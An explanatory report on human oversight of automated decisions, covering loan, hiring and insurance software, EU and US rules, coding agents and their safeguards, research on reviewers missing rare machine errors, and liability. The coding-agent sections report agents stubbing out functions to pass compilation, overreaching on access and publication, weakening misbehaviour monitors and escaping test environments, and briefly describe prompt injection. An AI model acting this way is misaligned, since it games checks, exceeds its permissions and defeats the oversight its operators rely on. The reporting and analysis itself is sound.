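Recruiters and loan officers have biases too, so replacing the software with people would not remove bias. Some biases are easier to test for in software. An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's age, and compare the scores. This test is less reliable on a human recruiter, who may remember the first application or behave more carefully when watched.

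There is also evidence that automation can reduce discrimination. Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses, which private lenders issued without bearing any credit risk. After traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. This was partly because automation lowered costs enough to make small loans worthwhile, but removing human discretion seems to have helped as well. The result is encouraging for automating paperwork, but it is weaker evidence about software that predicts who will repay.

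Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Human recruiters interviewed some applicants and an AI voice system interviewed others, but human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and more of them were still in the job after a month. One likely reason is that the AI covered the relevant topics more consistently.

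If software can approve 62% of requests immediately, most patients avoid a wait and clinicians have more time for the rest. Automatically approving requests but requiring human review before any refusal makes sense when a wrong refusal is the more serious mistake. It is less suitable for loans, where a wrong approval can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

Applying a rule consistently is an advantage only if the rule is sound. Robodebt applied an unsound rule consistently, so it repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

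### What counts as human review

The SCHUFA case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

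The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organization might try to avoid it by having a person sign off on each one. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole. Their guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled similarly in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the company's human review was little more than symbolic.

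Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The high-risk category includes most systems that score people's credit, screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits. Organisations that use these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but changes to the Act that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

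The United States relies more on state laws, which vary in how much they let software do:

- California has required since January 2025 that a doctor or another qualified health professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas has barred automated systems since September 2025 from making such refusals, even in part.
- Arizona has required since July 2026 that a medical director review each refusal individually and use independent judgement.

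These laws generally do not apply to Medicare, so they offer little protection to patients in the WISeR pilot or the UnitedHealth case.

California and Colorado will apply broader rules to automated decisions from January 2027. California's privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before software replaces human judgement in important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs. People will generally be able to opt out or appeal to a person. The rules won't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado passed a wider law in 2024, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect.

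Some researchers doubt that people can reliably provide the checks these laws call for. At a minimum, reviewers need enough time to read the file, evidence beyond the software's summary, and the freedom to disagree without hurting their performance ratings. Cigna's 1.2 seconds was too short to read a file. The UnitedHealth case may depend partly on whether staff were free to disagree.

Regulators could also test reviewers directly by adding a few deliberately wrong refusals to the queue each week and stopping any that reviewers approve before they reach a claimant. This would show whether a reviewer who never overrules the software is working with an excellent system or not reading the files.

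## AI agents that write and run software

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, too many for the person in charge to study each one. Some of those actions change or delete things immediately, whereas an insurance reviewer's bad refusal leaves a file that somebody can reopen. How well the person oversees the agent therefore depends heavily on which actions they check.

Programmers already rely heavily on these agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

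### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the actions the model specifies. For example, the owner of an online shop might want an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for delivery.

1. The program gives the model the goal and a list of tools it may use, such as reading a file or running a command.
2. The model writes a plan, which might be to find the code that adds up the bill, correct it and test it.
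3. The model requests a tool, for example a search for the word "delivery".
4. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model chooses another step based on the results. The loop repeats until the model reports that the bug is fixed, asks the owner a question or reaches a limit on time or cost.

The model only produces text. Its requests have no effect until a program carries them out, so developers put many of their safeguards between the request and the action.

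The agent reads the results of each step, so it can often repair its own mistakes. If a test fails, it tries something else. But the owner can't foresee every step the agent will take toward an ordinary goal. An agent fixing the delivery charge might check its work by placing an order through the live payment system. The results can also contain hostile text. In an attack engineers call prompt injection, a web page might include hidden instructions to send customer data to a stranger.

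### The usual safeguards

Most of the usual safeguards correspond to a form of oversight, but some work without anyone checking individual actions.

| Safeguard | How it works | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The program waits for the user to accept an action | Prior approval |
| Plan approval | The user accepts a plan before the work starts | Prior approval |
| Code review | A programmer reads a finished change before it joins the main program | Prior approval |
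| Interruption | The user watches the agent and can stop it | Live supervision |
| Question from the agent | The agent pauses when the instructions are unclear | Help on request |
| Bug report | Someone affected by a fault complains | Appeal |
| Activity logs | Staff look for patterns across many sessions | Audit of outcomes |
| Sandbox | A closed-off area limits what the agent can reach | None during the work, though a person sets the limits |
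| Automated tests | Software checks that the program still behaves correctly | None during the work, though a person should decide what to test |
| Backups and undo | Staff can restore an earlier version | None, but they make late corrections possible |

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, much as an operating domain limits where a driverless taxi can drive. This prevents whole classes of accident, since an agent with no access to the payment system cannot charge anyone's card, but it also stops the agent from testing its repair on that system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

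Changes to code are easy to undo because programmers use version control software, which keeps old versions. This does not help when an agent deletes a customer database that nobody backed up or publishes private data.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how people supervised the agent. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share rose above 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

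Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in when they see it going wrong. Growing trust may not fully explain this shift. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. People who had bad experiences with the agent probably also gave up long before their 750th session.

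Watching is easy for a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but the very longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

More recent data suggest that the prompts gave little protection anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company ran much the same test that regulators could use on insurance reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command.

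The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which an AI classifier judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands that testers rejected got past the classifier. If both had needed to approve each command, together they would have stopped

937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%

The human approval would have added about half a percentage point.

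Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people leave it running, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But that does not easily explain why the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

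Evidence from real work also favors the automated check, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

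The classifier makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Blocking a harmless command is a fairly minor mistake, because the agent can usually find another way to do the job or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval.

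On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, so for many people the automated check did not replace careful review. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People do seem to exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user can easily see that a plan to rewrite the shop's whole billing system to fix one delivery charge is excessive, but will find it much harder to judge the 60th technical command of the afternoon, especially if the previous 59 were fine.

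### How much work people hand over

Published figures on delegation vary widely because they measure different things. Google attributed 75% of its new code to AI in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The 1,149 technology professionals in a Sonar survey estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

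Neither figure measures how much of the judgement has moved to software. Google's engineers still had to approve the code, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. A programmer who describes a change precisely, rejects two attempts and accepts the third has made most of the important decisions, even without typing any of the code.

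OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation, because it estimates how often agents finished the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

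OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who relied on the 46% average would supervise agents too closely on the monitoring and too loosely on the coding.

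People also keep most of the decisions about what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August agents did more of the building and testing but still rarely did high-level planning. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

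The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a broader range of jobs, using real freelance projects, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Despite this rapid progress, a client who accepted every delivery unchecked would still get work below a professional's standard more than half the time.

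### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some projects can hand over far more than these averages suggest. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its 535,496 lines were written in a language called Zig, and its developers were tired of fixing memory errors that another language, Rust, can often detect automatically. In May 2026 its creator used AI agents, about 64 at once at the peak, to move the whole program to Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year without AI, and puts the AI bill at $165,000.

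Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an Anthropic model before its release. But Willison (2026) confirmed that the result is real by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

The final change added more than a million lines, far too many for one engineer to read closely. Sumner relied on several other checks:

- For each piece of code, one agent wrote it and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
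- The new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks on each of the main operating systems.
- Sumner monitored the agents, read much of the code beside the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.
- When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting each instance by hand.

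The tests were essential, but an agent can satisfy a test without doing the work. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. New instructions to the reviewers stopped this within hours. Before accepting the final version, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

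Nineteen known faults still got through, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but the Rust compiler removes the equivalent check, and any code inside it, from the version that users receive. The removed code registered a file for a feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but broke for some users. The new release also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one.

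Bun was an unusually good candidate for delegation because the old program showed what the new one should do in nearly every situation, and the tests already existed. Someone who asks an agent for a new program has neither advantage. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into them and the program, so the tests will pass even though the program is wrong.

### Agents that go too far

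Agents usually cause trouble by pursuing a reasonable goal in the wrong way. Google DeepMind (2026) analysed a million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the events its monitoring flagged did not involve hostile intent. Many occurred because an agent misinterpreted a request or was too eager to complete it.

Three near misses inside Anthropic fit that description, and the automated check stopped all of them. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another, told to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to grant full administrative control of the account. A third tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.

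The failed upload is probably the most instructive. The user wanted to share a report, and uploading it to the public site would have done that. The user didn't mention confidentiality because a colleague would have taken it for granted. Undoing the upload would not have helped either, since somebody could have copied the report before the user took it down.

EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to require safeguards. OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring and restricted internet access since a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

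### Why teams of agents check less

Agents working together can do damage even when each action looks routine. This happened about two minutes into the main stage of the Bun project, when Sumner had agents working through 1,448 files in a shared folder. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unfinished changes, perhaps to get a clean start. Another ran the command that restores them. A third ran one that discards everything not yet saved to the project's history.

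Programmers use all three commands every day when they work alone. In a shared folder, each command also affected everyone else's unfinished work. A person approving the commands one at a time might well have accepted them all, because the danger depended on what the other agents were doing.

The damage was small because the agents had only just started and the original program was safe. Sumner banned the commands and later divided the agents among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. The separate copies, a kind of sandbox, limited how much work a single mistake could disrupt.

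Teams of agents can also be less careful than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents on software and consulting tasks and found that those in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. They traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see in bystanders who each assume that someone else will call for help.

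Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

In the Bun project, by contrast, criticism by other agents caught many bugs, probably because Sumner's reviewers had no other job. An agent that has to finish its own work as well as comment on everyone else's can leave the checking to others, but a reviewer with sole responsibility for finding faults in one change cannot. People often leave checking to others too, so an organisation that puts three employees in charge of an agent may get less checking than one that names a single person.

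### Why reviewing becomes the bottleneck

When people wrote code by hand, writing usually took much longer than reading, so reviewers could keep up. Agents have reversed this. At its peak, the Bun project produced about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful programmer can review 500 lines an hour, one minute of output takes

1,300 ÷ 500 = 2.6 hours

to review. At that speed, reading the entire change would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Most of the time saved by using agents would be lost again.

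Ordinary teams face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check submit about 25% more changes. Suppose a team used to submit 32 changes a week and its reviewers could handle 36. With 25% more, the team submits 40, so the queue grows by four a week and reaches 48 after 12 weeks.

The reviewers could clear the weekly load by spending 10% less time on each change. Nobody would object to one such cut, and it might do no harm. But the agents will get faster again, and repeated small cuts can reduce a careful reading to a glance without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

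Each review may also become harder. Programmers who write a function learn why it works and where it might fail, but a reviewer of an agent's code has to work this out by reading it. The agent can explain the code, but its explanation may also be wrong.

Hiring enough reviewers to read everything would be expensive, so teams have to decide which changes most need human review. Code that deletes old customer records deserves a slow reading by someone who knows the system, because a mistake there may be hard to notice and hard to reverse, unlike a mistake in the colour of a button.

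Teams can also release a change to a few users before everyone gets it. Bun's developers offered the Rust version as an early test release, and Claude Code switched to it in June 2026. Sumner writes that it started slightly faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch.

A gradual release is good at revealing crashes and other faults that users notice, but much worse at revealing security holes, which can go unnoticed for months until an attacker finds them. Bun's team therefore ran 11 rounds of AI security review after accepting the new code, and it now runs constant tests that feed deliberately strange input to the parts that read outside files. When these tests find a bug, an agent writes the repair and a person reviews it. By July there had been about 15 such repairs, few enough for someone to read each one properly.

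## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A programmer with time to read an AI agent's fix carefully may still miss a mistake in it. Psychologists were studying this problem decades before coding agents existed, among people who supervise factories, fly aircraft and X-ray luggage. They found that people are especially likely to miss faults that seldom occur, which makes a reliable machine's mistakes harder to catch.

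### Watching for rare mistakes

Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in.

A company often automates a decision because software makes it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to judge whether the software got it right. Operators who rarely do the work by hand also get out of practice, so Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies do not settle how far this loss of skill affects doctors.

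People also watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a long time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found that this complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Neglecting the part of a job that usually runs without help is reasonable on most days, but it means nobody is watching when the machine fails.

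People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if searching is their only task. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

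*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. People could tell targets from harmless items about as well when targets were rare, but they wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Lapses of attention probably contribute too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of 60 people.

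When errors are rare, it can be rational for reviewers to want more evidence before overturning a decision, because most of the decisions that suspicious reviewers overturn are correct. But reviewers employed to catch a few dangerous errors may catch a smaller share of them as the machine improves.

### When the machine gives wrong advice

People who review AI output usually see the machine's answer alongside the case, and a wrong answer can mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image was a suggested grade from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

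| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group followed bad advice, or made some other mistake, more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

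The mammogram results supply measured values for the review formula, e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the machine's errors (c) and spoiled 17.7% of its correct answers (w). The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so e is 30%:

0.30 × 0.545 + 0.70 × 0.177 ≈ 28.7%

Their review therefore lowered the error rate, though only slightly. The inexperienced radiologists, with a c of 19.8% and a w of 20.3%, raised it to 38.3%. If c and w stayed the same while the software got better or worse, the results would be:

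| Software's error rate | After review by very experienced radiologists | After review by inexperienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39.8% | 56.2% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| 10% | 21.4% | 26.3% |
| 2% | 18.4% | 21.5% |

Human review reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above w ÷ (c + w), where c is the share of the software's errors that reviewers correct and w is the share of its correct answers that reviewers get wrong. That threshold is 28% for the very experienced group and 51% for the inexperienced one. Useful medical software should have an error rate well below both.

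The bottom rows are too pessimistic as a forecast. Radiologists would learn to trust software that was wrong only 2% of the time and would overrule it less, so w would fall. Many of the wrong grades may also have been small disagreements, which matter less than a missed cancer. Still, if these radiologists kept catching 45.5% of the software's errors, w would have to fall from 17.7% to below 0.93% before they improved on it.

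Someone who becomes less willing to overrule the machine will usually overrule fewer of its errors too. The very experienced group's skill at telling good suggestions from bad, measured as d′, was about 0.8. At that level, a reviewer working with software that errs 2% of the time makes the fewest mistakes by almost never overruling it. To improve on the software, a reviewer needs either much greater skill or information that the software lacks, such as a patient's report of a lump.

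### Whether people and AI do better together

The mammogram experiment involved only 27 people and an invented product, but a much larger body of research is consistent with its findings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

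They used Hedges' g to compare such different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for sample size. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average mark 2.3 points lower.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better using the stronger one alone.

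The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks and got both results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
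| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Most of that research predates modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the results. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

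The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. But the pattern has appeared in two sets of studies with little overlap, and AI has become better than people at many more tasks since most of those experiments.

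Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts that these doctors' diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better than that of doctors with conventional resources, even though the model performed well alone.

Experiments may exaggerate how readily people defer to AI in real work. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment could not be reliably distinguished from the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

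### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments have often required human oversight without first testing whether people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by software. Under others, officials must be free to overrule the software, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and weigh other evidence.

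Green argues that people mostly fail at all of this. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were right about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overruled risk scores, but often to detain defendants the software had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

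The second part of the argument is that oversight rules make unreliable software look safe without correcting anything. An agency can justify buying the software by saying that an official will check it, and can then blame the official when the software fails.

Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without his COMPAS score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by influencing it, so a score that can only confirm what a judge has already decided is useless.

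This criticism clearly applies to rules that require only a human decision-maker. Cigna's doctors could have met such a rule while spending 1.2 seconds on each claim. The criticism is less convincing as a general claim about people. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, and the bird experiment shows how much a capable person can add. There are also reasons other than accuracy to involve an official.

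Green would still allow human oversight, but agencies would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need approval before using the software. If officials would have to overrule a system constantly to make it safe, the agency should repair or abandon it. This burden seems reasonable because an agency can measure c and w in a trial before it relies on its reviewers.

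### Training and independent first judgements

Green cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Expertise in the task itself seems to help more, as it did with the mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes another breast-imaging simulation, in which more senior residents were much less susceptible to the bias, though only 20 residents took part.

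A more promising method is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also protects opinions the machine might otherwise shape. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the views it suggested.

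Independent judgements are valuable because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone. A doctor who has already seen the AI's diagnosis and agrees with it adds much less information.

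The drawback is that a reviewer who judges every case first saves no time and then has to compare the answers. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An independent first look is also not always necessary. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial saw the AI's score first and still found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI.

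### Explanations

Explanations are a popular remedy with regulators, but the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. In some experiments Green cites, explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. A link to a court decision meets that condition because a lawyer can look the case up in a minute. A list of five factors behind a credit score probably does not, because a loan officer who wants to know whether those factors justify a refusal has to assess the whole application, even if the list sounds convincing.

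In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave an explanation. This is limited evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, because a persuasive explanation raises the average score when the AI is right, even if it also makes people less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

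### Planted test cases

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some to make them more common. Airports already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain.

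*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. Students searched for a T or an O hidden among similar letters, and the researchers added one planted case for every three real ones. In an experiment with 32 students, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

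The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, with 160 students, those who saw only one of the two letters in the planted cases got no better at finding the other. So an insurer that tests its reviewers with mismatched billing codes may not help them notice when software has misread a patient's history.

Planting cases is also a lot of work for a modest gain. Suppose that software makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and that the method works as well for reviewers as it did for the students. The reviewers would catch about 15 more errors, but they would have to read some 3,300 planted cases to do it. Planting fewer cases might work nearly as well, but the experiments did not establish how few would be enough.

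Earlier attempts to reduce misses had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

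Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right strengthened the effect of rarity, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Bainbridge objected that operators will stop trusting a machine if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Distrustful reviewers could start to overrule good decisions and cancel out the benefit of planting errors, so it makes sense to reveal each planted error straight afterwards.

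### Sending people the doubtful cases

Organisations can also send people only the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong, so that reviewers see a higher share of real errors. Suppose again that software makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and that its 300 least confident answers contain 100 of them. At the rates measured for very experienced radiologists, people reviewing those 300 would correct about 45 errors and introduce about 35 new ones, leaving about 190 in total. If they reviewed all 10,000 cases, the total would be about 1,840.

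Another version leaves every case with a person but flags the ones that deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Some of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models.

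The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show how much the traffic light contributed. The system in the trial was also wrong half the time, which doctors would rarely encounter in practice. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could stay green beside a dangerous recommendation.

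Dividing a task between a person and a machine may work better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, but the comparison was between studies, so the difference may have other causes. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way. The person still has to be good at their part, unlike the remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin.

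Targeted review also misses errors the machine makes with high confidence. In the example, 100 errors remain among the 9,700 unreviewed cases. A random sample of 500 of those cases would contain about five errors. A reviewer who notices fewer than half of them would report about two, which would make the software's error rate on those cases look less than half as high as it is. Such an audit needs several skilled reviewers who have not seen the machine's answer.

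## Who is liable when a delegated decision causes harm

When a reviewer misses an AI system's mistake and someone is hurt, that person has to work out whom to sue and what to prove. Few countries have liability rules written for AI, so most claims rely on much older rules about negligence, defective products, employers and contracts.

### One injury under four rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses AI software to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A woman on a blood thinner brings in a prescription for an antibiotic that makes the blood thinner much stronger. The software shows a green light, and a pharmacist approves the prescription after looking at the screen for 20 seconds. The woman ends up in hospital with internal bleeding and loses €40,000 in earnings and medical costs.

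| Rule | Who pays | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | That this person or company fell below a reasonable standard of care, and that this caused the bleeding |
| Employer's liability | The pharmacy chain | That the pharmacist was negligent while doing the job |
| Product liability | The software's maker | That the software was defective and that the defect caused the bleeding |
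| Contract | Whoever broke a promise to her | What the promise was, that the other side broke it, and what she lost as a result |

Negligence is the hardest claim to predict. If most competent pharmacists would have trusted the green light, the pharmacist may not have been careless. The woman might do better to argue that the chain was negligent, because it never tested the software or because it allowed staff only 20 seconds per prescription.

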